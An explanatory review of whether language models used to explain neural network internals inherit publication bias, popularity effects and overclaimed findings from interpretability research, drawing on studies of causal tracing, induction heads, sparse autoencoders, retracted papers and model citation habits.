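# Do language models' explanations of AI internals inherit the biases of the research literature?

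## How language models explain other models, and how bias could enter

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains the behaviour of neural networks by studying their internal computations. Developers design the training procedure, but training sets the network's parameters, and developers almost never know what those parameters do. Researchers therefore work backwards from the trained network. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes this work as breaking the network into parts, proposing what each part does, and then checking the proposals.

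People used to do nearly all the work of explaining a network's parts by hand. Since 2023, researchers have used large language models to propose many of the explanations. These models are neural networks trained on enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next, and that text includes interpretability papers, blog posts and tutorials. When a language model is given measurements from part of a network, its explanation of what that part does may therefore depend more on what the model learned from that research than on the measurements. If the research is biased or wrong, the explanation could be biased or wrong in the same way.

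How often this happens is largely unknown. Only a few experiments have tested it in interpretability. Much of the remaining evidence comes from language models used in other sciences, and it applies here only by analogy.

### Neurons, features, heads and circuits

The *subject model* is the network under study, and the *explainer* is the language model that writes the explanation. Most current subject models are transformers, the architecture behind nearly all language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and represents each token as a long list of numbers, which it passes through a stack of layers. These intermediate numbers are the model's activations.

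A *neuron* is a unit that computes a single number for each token. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. Even this neuron's role is ambiguous, since it could signal that the next word needs a capital letter or help keep a running count of sentences. Many neurons are harder still to explain because they respond to several apparently unrelated things, which researchers call polysemanticity. For example, one neuron in Inception v1, an early image-recognition network, responds to both cars and cats.

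Partly for that reason, much recent work studies *features*. A feature is a direction in the model's activations, or a pattern across many neurons, that researchers treat as one unit of meaning. They often find features with a sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. For example, Han, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, examined a feature that responds to the ending of "can't" but not to "won't" or "don't". As Sharkey and colleagues point out, nobody has yet given a satisfying formal definition of a feature, so "one unit of meaning" is a working assumption.

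An *attention head* moves information from some token positions to others. A previous-token head, for instance, moves information to each position from the one just before it.

A *circuit* is a set of components that together carry out a task. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) gives an example from image models, where curve-detecting features can feed later neurons that represent more complex shapes. Circuits in language models can be much larger. One published circuit, which Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) re-examined in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, has 64 attention heads. It handles prompts that put an apple in box C and a cat in box D, then have the model complete a sentence about what box C contains. The original researchers sorted the heads into four groups and named one "value fetcher" heads because it seemed to retrieve the contents of the right box.

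### The labelling procedure of 2023

The basic method for automated explanation comes from OpenAI. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to explain all 307,200 neurons in a version of GPT-2.

In *Automated Interpretability*, Atkinson and Feucht (2024) ran about 50,000 passages of text through the subject model and recorded how strongly a neuron activated on each token. They showed the 20 passages with the strongest activations to the explainer model. In the layout that the research group EleutherAI describes, each line held one token and, after a tab, its activation. The explainer then wrote a short phrase describing what the neuron responds to, and another model scored the phrase by using it to predict activations on other text.

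Most of the labels scored poorly on the procedure's own measure. Over 1,000 scored well, but *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) found high error rates even among GPT-4's most confident explanations.

The explainer's limited evidence matters most for the question of bias. It saw twenty passages, all from the extreme end of the range, and nothing about what the neuron's output did later in the network. Many different phrases fit that evidence, so the choice between them must depend on something else. Sharkey and colleagues raise the same concern about people who read such passages, who may project familiar concepts onto a network that uses unfamiliar ones. Strongly activating examples often yield a plausible explanation even for an arbitrarily chosen direction, they note, so a label's plausibility is weak evidence that it is right.

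### Three present-day set-ups

*One-shot labelling* uses the 2023 method with newer components. The explainer receives a fixed set of evidence and answers once. EleutherAI put the cost of labelling 1.5 million GPT-2 features this way at about $1,300 with an open model, compared with roughly $200,000 for earlier methods. The evidence need not be text passages. Haklay and colleagues, for example, gave a one-shot explainer the results of standard experiments on attention heads and asked it what each head did.

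A *verbaliser* takes the activations themselves as input and describes them in words. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to accept another model's activations at placeholder positions in a prompt and answer questions about them. In one test, based on the game Taboo, each subject model had been trained to give hints about a secret word, such as "gold" or "moon", but never say it. The verbaliser named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method for reading activations. No conversation in the test contained the word, so the verbaliser could not have found it by summarising the text. But verbalisers can miss concepts that are present in the activations, as *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes.

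A more recent design is the natural language autoencoder, described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026). It pairs a verbaliser with a second model that is trained to rebuild the original activation from the verbaliser's text alone. Training rewards the verbaliser for text that keeps the squared distance between the original and rebuilt activations small. This objective doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. Both models start as copies of the subject model and are first trained on summaries written by another language model, and the style of those summaries persists through later training.

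The resulting explanations sometimes contain false details. For a passage about a historical dynasty, the verbaliser might get the theme right but name a king whom the passage never mentions. The king plausibly comes from the verbaliser's general knowledge of the dynasty. If so, the verbaliser is using recalled knowledge to fill a gap in the evidence, although this example concerns history rather than interpretability.

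An *interpretability agent* chooses and runs its own experiments on the subject model over several rounds. An early one, MAIA, studied image models by generating or editing pictures, observing how a neuron responded, and planning the next test. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) built an agent for language models. It writes twelve prompts it expects to activate a feature and twelve matched prompts it expects not to, measures the results, and revises its hypothesis. A one-shot label had linked one feature to expressions of knowledge and understanding in technology and troubleshooting. After testing, all of the agent's top hypotheses described the feature as responding to informal French.

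The case is more persuasive than the headline figures. With the two stronger explainers, a refined hypothesis ranked above the original label for about 80% of features. But as many as four refined hypotheses competed against one original, and if all five were equally good, a refined one would come first 80% of the time by chance. Han and colleagues made a cleaner comparison, using GPT-5 to produce both their agent's explanations and one-shot labels in the style of Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts such labels. They sampled only ten features per layer, but at all twelve layers tested, across three subject models, text written from the agent's explanations activated the features more reliably than text written from the labels.

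Experiments can show an agent that its first idea was wrong, but they do not remove the influence of what it has read, because the agent still chooses which hypotheses to test.

The boundaries between these set-ups are already changing. *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too* (Willison, 2026) describes new work in which frontier language models interpret and modify a small network's raw parameters, given as a plain list of numbers.

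### Three biases in the published record

*Publication bias* is the over-representation of positive results in print, because researchers less often write up null and negative results and journals less often accept them. A similar selection happens within individual interpretability papers. According to Sharkey and colleagues, working out a circuit usually takes several rounds of guessing and testing, but papers rarely include more than the final description. A model trained on those papers gets many more examples of hypotheses that survived testing than of hypotheses that failed.

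A *popularity effect* is the tendency of well-known papers, methods and ideas to attract further attention that their evidence doesn't warrant. Attention in this field is concentrated. Of the six circuit analyses that Haklay and colleagues collected from the literature, four were about versions of GPT-2, a model from 2019. This concentration doesn't prove a popularity effect, since small, open models are convenient to study, but it means that the training text contains far more about how GPT-2 works than about how most other models work.

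An *overclaimed finding* is a result stated more broadly or firmly than the evidence supports, either by its authors or in later accounts. Earlier researchers had described one attention head in the small language model Pythia-160M as a previous-token head. Haklay and colleagues checked it on 150 samples of ordinary text and found that it gave the most attention to the previous token in only 42% of cases. The label describes something the head does, but it is too broad as a general account of the head.

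It is not always clear which account overclaims. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that Nick Cammarata, who helped pioneer the study of individual neurons, now thinks the neuron that responds to cars and cats is responding to a V shape that both share. He also thinks researchers have misread much of the apparent tangle inside networks. One researcher called the post a major moment in scientific history, while Chris Potts of Stanford University considered it little more than a hunch. Future language models will train on both the older account and Cammarata's. How often each appears in the training data will depend on how much people write about it, and that may have little to do with which is right.

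### What counts as inheriting a bias

The explainer's *literature prior* is what it expects the explanation to be before it sees any data, based on the published research in its training text. *Recall* means producing an answer from training text instead of the supplied data. *Evidence grounding*, the opposite of recall, means that the explainer keeps its answer when the supplied evidence stays the same, changes it when the evidence changes, and withdraws it when the evidence is removed.

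An explanation inherits a bias from the literature when it meets two conditions:

- it would have stayed the same if the data had been different;
- the published account it follows is skewed or wrong.

Suppose an explainer receives data from the Pythia head and answers "previous-token head". A researcher could then substitute data from a head that clearly attends elsewhere. If the answer stays the same, the explainer was repeating the published label and has inherited its overclaim. If the answer changes, the explainer was using the data, and the original answer needs another explanation. Perhaps the Pythia head does attend to the previous token on the prompts used.

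In the actual study, the agent's experiments did not consistently show a previous-token pattern, and its hypothesis disagreed with the published label, which prompted the larger check. This is direct evidence from interpretability research that an explainer can depart from a published account, though it is only one case. It is unclear whether the agent's underlying model, Claude Opus 4.1, had learned that label in training, so the agent may have had no prior expectation to overcome.

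Without the condition about the published account, every recalled answer would count as a bias, including correct ones. Haklay and colleagues found that the same model could list the heads of one famous circuit, with their roles, before running any experiment. To the extent that the published account is accurate, reciting it introduces no error about the subject model. But a correct answer that an explainer could have given without examining the model is very weak evidence that it can discover how a circuit works, and the models people most want to explain have no published answer to recite.

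Dropping the condition about the data causes a different confusion, since an explanation can follow the data and be wrong as a result. In work that Sharkey and colleagues cite, human annotators gave very different meanings to the same directions in BERT, an earlier language model, depending on which text collection the examples came from. An explainer that made the same mistake would be reading its examples correctly but would need better ones.

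A model can also fail to use the data for reasons other than bias from the literature. The one-shot label that missed the informal French was a poor reading of the evidence, but there is no reason to think that any paper had described that feature. General expectations about language could have produced the error just as well. The error rate of automatic labels therefore does not measure inherited bias, and is probably much higher than the rate of errors caused by that bias.

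Prior knowledge also helps models write explanations. Han and colleagues describe a feature that activates on Python's "RLock", C++'s "mutex" and Java's "synchronized". The strings look nothing alike, and an explainer needs some knowledge of programming to recognize that all three stop parallel processes from interfering with one another. OpenAI found that more capable explainers wrote better-scoring labels, which is consistent with this, although more capable models also differ in ways other than knowledge.

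Knowledge of interpretability research can help in the same way. A small transformer learned to do modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) using a method based on Fourier transforms, which researchers worked out only afterwards. An explainer whose training text includes that result can suggest the same method for another network that adds numbers. This saves a lot of effort if the suggestion is right. Otherwise, the explainer starts from a wrong answer that sounds expert and has to abandon it when measurements contradict it.

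## What is skewed in published research on model internals

A language model can only inherit a bias that the published research has. The clearest measurements of such bias come from machine learning applied to physics, and they apply to interpretability only by analogy. For interpretability, the better evidence is the history of individual findings, from what researchers first claimed to how others retold it and what later experiments showed.

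### Publication bias in machine learning

Partial differential equations describe processes such as the flow of air and water, and many machine-learning researchers try to build neural networks that solve them faster than standard numerical methods do. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, gathered all 400 papers that cited one well-known article in this area and read the abstracts. Of the 232 abstracts that indicated how well a method had performed, 220 mentioned only positive results, 12 mentioned both positive and negative results, and none mentioned only negative results.

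A share of 95% doesn't prove that negative results went missing, because researchers pick ideas they expect to work, and papers that cite a successful article may not be typical. Psychology's Registered Reports provide a useful comparison. Journals accept them before anyone knows the results, so the outcome can't affect publication. According to figures collected in *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026), 96% of 152 standard psychology papers had positive results, compared with 44% of 71 Registered Reports.

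Machine learning has no such group, so McGreivy and Hakim looked for a substitute. They took 76 papers that claimed a method was faster than a standard one or needed less computation, and 60 papers on physics-informed neural networks, which specialists know to be slower than standard methods. Of the 76, 80% mentioned the advantage in the abstract. Only 8% of the physics-informed papers mentioned relative speed there, and only 12% mentioned it anywhere. The design exaggerates this gap somewhat, because the 76 included only papers that compared speeds somewhere. But every physics-informed paper used a standard solver to check accuracy, so its authors must have had some idea how long the solver took, and most papers didn't report it.

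Weak baselines make the positive results look better than they are. A baseline is the existing method against which researchers compare a new one. McGreivy and Hakim required a fair comparison to meet two conditions:

- the two methods must have equal accuracy or equal running time, since a standard solver can also run faster if it is allowed to be less accurate;
- the standard method must be an efficient one for that equation.

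Of the 76 papers claiming an advantage, 60 (79%) failed at least one condition. McGreivy and Hakim then repeated ten of the comparisons, mostly from highly cited papers, with stronger baselines, and the standard method did better in seven. In one of the other three, a reported speed-up of 1,000 times fell to 7 times. The original measurements could be accurate and still give readers a badly wrong impression.

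Selective reporting also skews the literature. Some researchers reported running times for only certain equations, or compared their method with a weak baseline in the abstract and a stronger one in the body of the paper.

Karl, Kemeter and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, trace much of this to incentives in machine learning. A typical paper proposes a method and tries to show that it predicts better than existing ones. If it doesn't, the researchers often drop the project because they don't expect to get it published. This pressure probably applies to interpretability papers that offer a better tool. It applies less directly to papers that describe how a particular circuit works, since those often have no existing method to beat, though the researchers still have to find a circuit worth describing.

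### The nearest counts for interpretability

No comparable count seems to exist for mechanistic interpretability as a whole. The nearest is *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026), which reviews 337 papers on what transformers learn about syntax. Many used probing, in which researchers train a small classifier to read some property, such as a word's part of speech, from a model's activations. Of 147 probing studies, 85% recovered the grammatical information they tested for. Of 140 mechanistic studies, 79% reported clear evidence of grammatical knowledge.

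Graichen and colleagues think publication bias may explain part of these figures. But language models do learn a lot of grammar. Their average score was 72% on a benchmark where guessing would score 50%, so even an unbiased literature would contain mostly positive results. The review also relied on each paper's reported conclusions, and only 19% of studies intervened on the model. Most of the positive findings therefore show that grammatical information is present in the activations, which is weaker evidence than showing that the model uses it.

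In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) tested reproducibility by having an AI agent run the code behind 30 interpretability projects. More than 90% had at least one reproducibility failure. AI agents had produced 20 of the projects and people the other ten, so this figure is not an error rate for the published literature. Many of the failures were mundane, such as missing software packages. Among the human projects, one lacked the code for two analyses in its paper, and another included a notebook file that would not open. Such gaps make results harder to check but don't show that the results are wrong.

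### Causal tracing and where facts are stored

Three well-known findings show in more detail how a claim can go beyond its evidence. Sometimes the original authors overstate their results, and sometimes later readers drop the caveats.

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, asked where a language model stores facts, such as the Space Needle being in Seattle. Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times:

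1. They give the model a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and record its activations.
2. They add random noise to the tokens for "The Space Needle", which usually makes the model get the city wrong.
3. They repeat the noisy run but restore one activation to its recorded value.

The importance of that activation is the probability of "Seattle" in the third run minus the probability in the second.

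Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered GPT-2 XL's probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single activation in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, brought back 8.7 points. Much of the effect at that position came from the feed-forward layers (MLPs), which process each token separately, and little from attention. Meng and colleagues proposed that MLPs in the middle of the network retrieve facts about a subject as the model processes the last token of its name.

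They tested this with ROME, an editing method that changes the weights of one MLP so that the model places the Space Needle in Paris, for example. Edits to the middle layers, roughly the ones tracing had pointed to, carried over best to reworded prompts.

Meng and colleagues called their account a hypothesis and noted that they had not studied logical, spatial or numerical knowledge. They also conjectured that any of the middle layers could store any given fact. Yet they wrote that the editing results suggested "an accurate understanding" of where and how the model stores facts. That inference was weak, because an edit can succeed in a layer that did not hold the original fact.

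Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested that step on individual facts. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, and editing works by overwriting it there, edits should succeed more often in layers where the fact's tracing score is high. They traced 652 facts that the model GPT-J knew and edited each of them at several layers. At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, the correlation between tracing score and editing success was slightly negative (−0.13). In most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing score raised this to 94.8%.

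Tracing also explained little when Hase and colleagues tried other editing methods, including ordinary fine-tuning, and other tasks, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. Across these conditions, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. The ROME results alone would be weaker evidence, because ROME scored above 96% on average at every layer they tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain.

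The two papers' findings can both be true. Meng and colleagues found that, averaged over many facts, both tracing and editing pointed to the middle of the network. This can hold even if tracing a particular fact doesn't show where to edit it. Hase and colleagues still think tracing shows where the model carries information about a fact during its computation, while editing shows where a change will alter the answer.

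Later papers vary in how far they take this into account. *Trace and Edit Relation Associations in GPT* (2024) used tracing to choose the fifth MLP layer for its edits and cited successful editing at traced locations as support for the underlying theory, an inference Hase and colleagues had tested a year earlier. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) describes the role of early and middle MLPs as a finding on which editing methods build, though it also checked that tracing favoured the earlier layer in its own two-layer model. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) still followed Meng and colleagues' convention in choosing layers 3 to 10 of Gemma-2-2B, but also edited the same 1,000 facts using eight different ranges of layers, which is a more direct way to find out where editing works.

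### Induction heads and in-context learning

An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it makes "sat" more likely. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) proposed that these heads might be responsible for most in-context learning, a language model's ability to use earlier text in its prompt.

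They stated this cautiously, calling the evidence "preliminary and indirect" in their abstract and rating its strength for different kinds of model in a table. For small models made only of attention layers, they rated the causal evidence as strong because removing heads (ablation) had reduced in-context learning. For large models, they rated the evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning as medium and correlational. Part of that evidence was that induction heads form during training just as in-context learning improves sharply.

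Olsson and colleagues also defined in-context learning as how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. They noted that the better-known meaning was few-shot learning, in which a model picks up a task from a few examples in its prompt. A reader who remembers only that induction heads explain in-context learning can easily assume that they explain few-shot learning.

*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compares induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Function-vector heads carry a compact representation of the task shown in the examples. Researchers can extract that representation and insert it into another run, and the model then performs the task without useful examples.

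Yin and Steinhardt's first ablations seemed to support the older account, since removing induction heads hurt few-shot accuracy more than removing random heads did. But induction heads and function-vector heads are correlated. In most models, the top function-vector heads also scored around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction. Yin and Steinhardt therefore removed induction heads while leaving the top 2% of function-vector heads in place. In models above a billion parameters, this hurt accuracy about as little as removing random heads did. When they removed function-vector heads and left the top induction heads in place, accuracy still fell sharply.

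On the measure that Olsson and colleagues used, however, removing induction heads had a larger effect than removing function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, although the difference narrowed as models grew. The original hypothesis therefore has some support under its own definition, but the evidence against it is much stronger when people extend it to few-shot learning in larger models.

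Readers did most of the simplifying in this case, but even a careful correction can simplify. Yin and Steinhardt correctly describe the original claim as a hypothesis in their introduction, but in their background section they describe the 2022 work as a study of attention-only models with one to three layers. Olsson and colleagues analysed 34 transformers in that work, including larger ones with MLPs.

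Later research has both used and complicated the correction. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) reports Yin and Steinhardt's finding accurately, then splits function-vector heads into those that promote the task's answer and those that suppress it. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) finds the same difference between the two measures in three more models. But two of those models, whose layers were added during training or run repeatedly, relied on induction heads more than the standard model did. How much induction heads matter seems to depend on architecture as well as size.

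Researchers also haven't settled on a definition of in-context learning. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) links induction heads to it using a third measure, how well a model completes text that it has to copy. An explainer trained on all these papers will therefore have several answers to what looks like one question in its training data.

### Sparse autoencoders as practical tools

Many researchers hoped that sparse autoencoders would be useful in practice, for example in detecting harmful requests. Published research on this question lacked comparisons more often than it made false claims. According to *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, relatively few studies had rigorously compared sparse autoencoders with standard methods, and most had used indirect measures, such as how accurately the autoencoder rebuilt a model's activations.

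*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared sparse autoencoders with standard methods for probing. Sparse autoencoders sometimes performed better on individual datasets, but adding them to a combination of standard methods did not consistently improve results. They also looked promising for finding misleading correlations and poor-quality data, but simpler tools gave similar results.

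In the same post, they say that they had wanted sparse autoencoders to win and that promising early results had repeatedly misled them. Each time, the advantage disappeared once they had worked hard to find a strong baseline. If they had stopped before that step, they could have written a positive paper without reporting any false numbers. McGreivy and Hakim found the same problem in physics.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reached a similar result in 2025, when they tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts that differed from the training prompts. Sparse autoencoders did worse than linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained directly on the model's activations. Partly because of this, the team gave fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, at least for now.

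The two negative results are not fully independent, since Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both. Both results also concern probing, and *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* explicitly leaves open whether sparse autoencoders are useful for other tasks. Concluding that they are useless would therefore also be an overclaim.

More recent work casts doubt on the indirect measures. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built artificial data with known features. In the conference version, three of four leading autoencoder designs recovered only 7–9% of those features, even though they captured about 71% of the variance. Real activations may be organised differently, but this shows that an autoencoder can rebuild its input fairly well and still miss most of the features that produced it.

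### A few small models and tasks

Much of the literature is about a few models. In the review of syntax research, BERT accounts for 30% of the results, and BERT and its variants together account for 58%. Graichen and colleagues suggest that BERT became dominant because it was available early, performed well and suited many research questions. They also see the field moving towards a broader range of models. English is the only language studied in 69% of the reviewed papers.

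No similar count exists for circuit research, but GPT-2 small has a comparable role there. Researchers have studied this 117-million-parameter model closely on a few narrow tasks. One is indirect-object identification, where the model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) and *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) both return to this task in GPT-2 small. The second paper also uses two other tasks in the same model, continuing a range of years with a later year and predicting acronyms.

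Researchers have good reasons to choose GPT-2 small. They can use existing circuit analyses, ready-made sparse autoencoders and well-tested software, and anyone developing a new method needs a case with a known answer to test it on. But if the accepted circuit is wrong or incomplete, researchers may reject a method for disagreeing with it. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* partly avoids this problem by also testing on small transformers built to carry out a known computation.

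Results from GPT-2 small may not carry over to larger models. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, includes GPT-2 small but warns that the model may rely on qualitatively different mechanisms from larger ones. The largest model in the benchmark, Llama-3.1 8B, has nearly 70 times as many parameters. Research on induction heads gives this warning some support. In Yin and Steinhardt's smallest model, induction heads and function-vector heads had similar effects on few-shot learning, and a difference appeared only in larger models.

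Even among small models, the most familiar family, GPT-2, can behave differently from others. In *Reading Without a Reader*, removing the strongest induction head clearly reduced copying in one OPT model and two Pythia models, all with fewer than half a billion parameters, but the effect was weak or statistically insignificant in the GPT-2 family.

### How well the field corrects itself

Interpretability researchers do publish corrections, some of them prominently. Kantamneni and colleagues presented their negative result at the International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's main conferences, and Korznikov and colleagues' paper appeared there a year later. The researchers behind the original findings have often helped. Hase and colleagues thank Kevin Meng and David Bau, who co-wrote the causal-tracing paper, for discussing their work. Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the induction-head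 paper, gave feedback on Yin and Steinhardt's paper.

Criticism may also change what researchers do. After an influential 2022 critique of probing, the number of probing studies of BERT-like models in Graichen and colleagues' database fell from 27 that year to 11 in 2023. The critique may not be the only cause, because research on syntax in transformers also peaked in 2022 and was shifting towards GPT-style models.

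These corrections all concern well-known claims, which are the easiest to correct in print. Karl and colleagues distinguish negative results about established methods from new ideas that fail, and argue that the former have a better reputation and are published more often. Many people use sparse autoencoders, so a paper showing that simpler tools outperform them has a ready audience, but few people would read about a circuit hypothesis that one researcher tested for a week and abandoned. Even when the Google DeepMind team had a negative result about one of the field's most popular methods, they released it as an informal post because they didn't think it would make a good paper.

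## How a model trained on the literature absorbs its skews

Interpretability researchers have published corrections to several well-known claims, but a correction improves a model's explanations only if it reaches the training text and changes what the model learns. The best evidence on whether this happens comes from medicine, law and studies of scientific citation. None of these studies concerns interpretability, and most of them tested models that developers have since replaced. Some examine training text and others examine models' answers, but none has traced a particular error from the text to the answers.

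### Retracted papers in the training text

Retraction is the clearest correction in science, because the journal formally withdraws the paper. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, checked how many retracted papers remain in peS2o, a public collection of scientific papers for training language models. Gracia preregistered the study, writing down the method and predictions for each step before running it. A search by title and year for 38,422 retracted papers found about 12,200, roughly one in three. The share was 48% in health and biology. In a checked sample of 145 papers, 115 (79%) had no mention of their retraction anywhere in the collection.

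Not all of these papers make false claims. The retraction notices cited errors or unreliable results for 27% of the matched papers and plagiarism for 11%, and a plagiarised result can be correct. The study's matching rule failed its first check, with 25 of 30 matches correct. Gracia then tested it on 150 new cases, of which 145 were correct, and adjusted the estimate. A single AI model did nearly all the reading and checking, and Gracia co-founded the company that develops the measurement tool. These weaknesses probably matter less for the count of matching titles than for the parts that required judgement.

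A model could still learn about a retraction from other text, such as news coverage. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (Thelwall, 2026) tested three open-weight models on 161 retracted papers that had attracted unusual attention online, which gave the models a good chance of having learned about the retractions. The models saw each paper's title and abstract and could not search the web. In 82–88% of cases, they answered that the paper had not been retracted.

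The models did have some information about which papers had been retracted. They flagged 12–18% of the retracted papers but at most about 0.1% of ordinary ones, and all three flagged the same 14 retracted papers, when fewer than one would be expected by chance. However, the reasons they gave for a retraction were often wrong. The prompt may also have caused some of the failures, since models often replied that the title and abstract did not mention a retraction, as if the task were to search that text.

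Models also rarely mention unprompted that a paper has been retracted or questioned. *Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which ChatGPT-4o-mini wrote 6,510 quality reports on 217 retracted or otherwise questionable papers. None of the reports mentioned the retractions or other concerns.

Whether a correction helps may depend on how clearly it is labelled. Gracia also studied European Union laws that were published with errors and later corrected by official notices. Five models answered 59 questions whose answers differed between the original and corrected versions. More than half of the responses matched neither version, and 45% of those that matched one gave the erroneous version. When the models were given both versions side by side, they picked the corrected one 53% of the time. When each version also had its date and a label identifying the correction,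 the four larger models picked the corrected one 99–100% of the time.

Corrections in interpretability rarely come with such a label. For example, Hase and colleagues' results on causal tracing did not change the text of the original paper, so a model trained on both papers has to infer from their contents which claims still hold. That may be easier than choosing between two nearly identical sentences of law, because the later paper names the earlier one and explains the problem. But the earlier paper doesn't mention the later one, and neither do the tutorials that repeated its claims before the correction appeared.

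Gracia also looked for a direct link between training text and what a model learns, and didn't find one. The test compared a legal language model, trained on a collection that includes the uncorrected laws, with the general model it started from. If the legal model had learned the errors from this training, it should have assigned higher probability to the erroneous passages more often than the general model did. It did so in 53.0% of pairs, compared with 54.6% for the general model. The training text contains errors and models do give erroneous answers, but this study doesn't establish that the errors in the text cause the erroneous answers.

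### Why famous papers come up more often

Repetition is a likely source of a popularity effect in language models. They tend to memorize text better the more often it appears in training, and a famous paper appears in many reference lists, blog posts and tutorials.

In *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, Niimi (2025) asked GPT-4.1 for five papers on each of 20 computer-science topics and checked all 100 references by hand. Fifteen were completely correct, 68 described a real paper but got some details wrong, and 17 described papers that do not exist. Among the real papers, reference accuracy rose with the logarithm of the paper's citation count (r = 0.75), so going from 10 to 100 citations improved accuracy about as much as going from 100 to 1,000. Above roughly 1,200 citations, the model reproduced references almost word for word. Citation count is only a proxy for how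 often a paper appeared in the training text, which Niimi did not measure directly.

In *How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?*, Algaba, Holst and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model favours famous papers, which is different from recalling them accurately. They gave GPT-4o the title, authors, year, venue and abstract of 10,000 papers from many fields, and asked it to suggest, without searching, as many references as each paper actually had. Of about 275,000 suggestions, 116,939 matched a real publication. About 90% of these were among the 10% most cited works in their field and year, and over 60% were in the top 1%, more than twice the share among the papers' own references.

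This comparison may exaggerate the model's preference for famous papers. If a model garbles its references to obscure papers, those references are excluded as fabrications, and the rest will skew towards famous papers even if the model has no preference for them. Algaba and colleagues therefore compared the surviving suggestions for each paper with an equal number of that paper's own most-cited references. The model's suggestions still had more citations. They were also about as close in topic to the paper as the human references were, so the model wasn't just listing classics regardless of subject.

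*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026), an audit of ten models, found the same tendency. It collected 69,557 citations in four fields and confirmed that 40,529 referred to real works. The median citation count of those real works was between about 360 and 1,130, depending on the model, compared with 50 to 100 for papers in these fields. This gap exaggerates the bias because researchers also cite well-known papers more than typical ones. Naser's prompts also asked for either "recent and influential" or "seminal and foundational" references, so the models were partly following instructions. Algaba and colleagues' comparison with human reference lists is fairer.

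In the audit, the models fabricated 27% of their references in natural language processing and AI, compared with 50% in structural engineering. Naser attributes this difference to how much of each field's literature is online and likely to be in the training text. Interpretability is part of AI research and most of its papers are free to read, so the training text probably covers its literature better than that of most sciences. If so, explainers will have a relatively strong literature prior about interpretability, including where the literature is wrong.

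The study closest to interpretability is *Citing Less Critically* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which covers natural language processing. The researchers removed every sentence containing a citation from 1,746 papers from three 2025 conferences, then asked six models to write replacements that cited real work. The papers appeared after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorised the missing sentences. The papers the models endorsed were up to 4.5 times as highly cited as the ones people endorsed.

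When people disagreed with earlier work or contrasted it with their own, they tended to cite recent, less well-known papers. The models' critical sentences cited papers 1.6 to 3.3 years older than people's did. The models' training cut-offs explain some of this, but the pattern remained when Liu and colleagues looked only at works published before the cut-offs. In interpretability, a paper that tests a famous claim is necessarily newer than the original and usually has fewer citations. A model that cites in this way could therefore be more likely to mention the claim than the test.

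### A preference that models share

In those studies, models could recognise famous papers by name. Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues removed most signs of fame in *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026). They used 120 real papers on knowledge distillation, a technique for training one model to imitate another. Each paper had between 50 and 500 citations, which excluded both classics and obscure work. The models saw the real titles and abstracts, but with invented authors, randomly reassigned years, and no venues or citation counts. In each prompt, the researchers showed a model 30 randomly chosen papers and asked for a short review or position piece citing at most ten of them.

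In trial runs without the limit of ten, models cited 22 to 27 of the 30 papers and showed no measurable preference.

With the limit, the models strongly favored some papers. Random choices would have given the twelve most-cited papers (the top tenth) 15.6% of all citations, which is more than 10% because some papers get picked more often by chance. For the eleven models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the share ranged from 23.3% to 30.2%. Each paper appeared in about 30 prompts, but every model had at least two papers that it never cited, and one model had 20.

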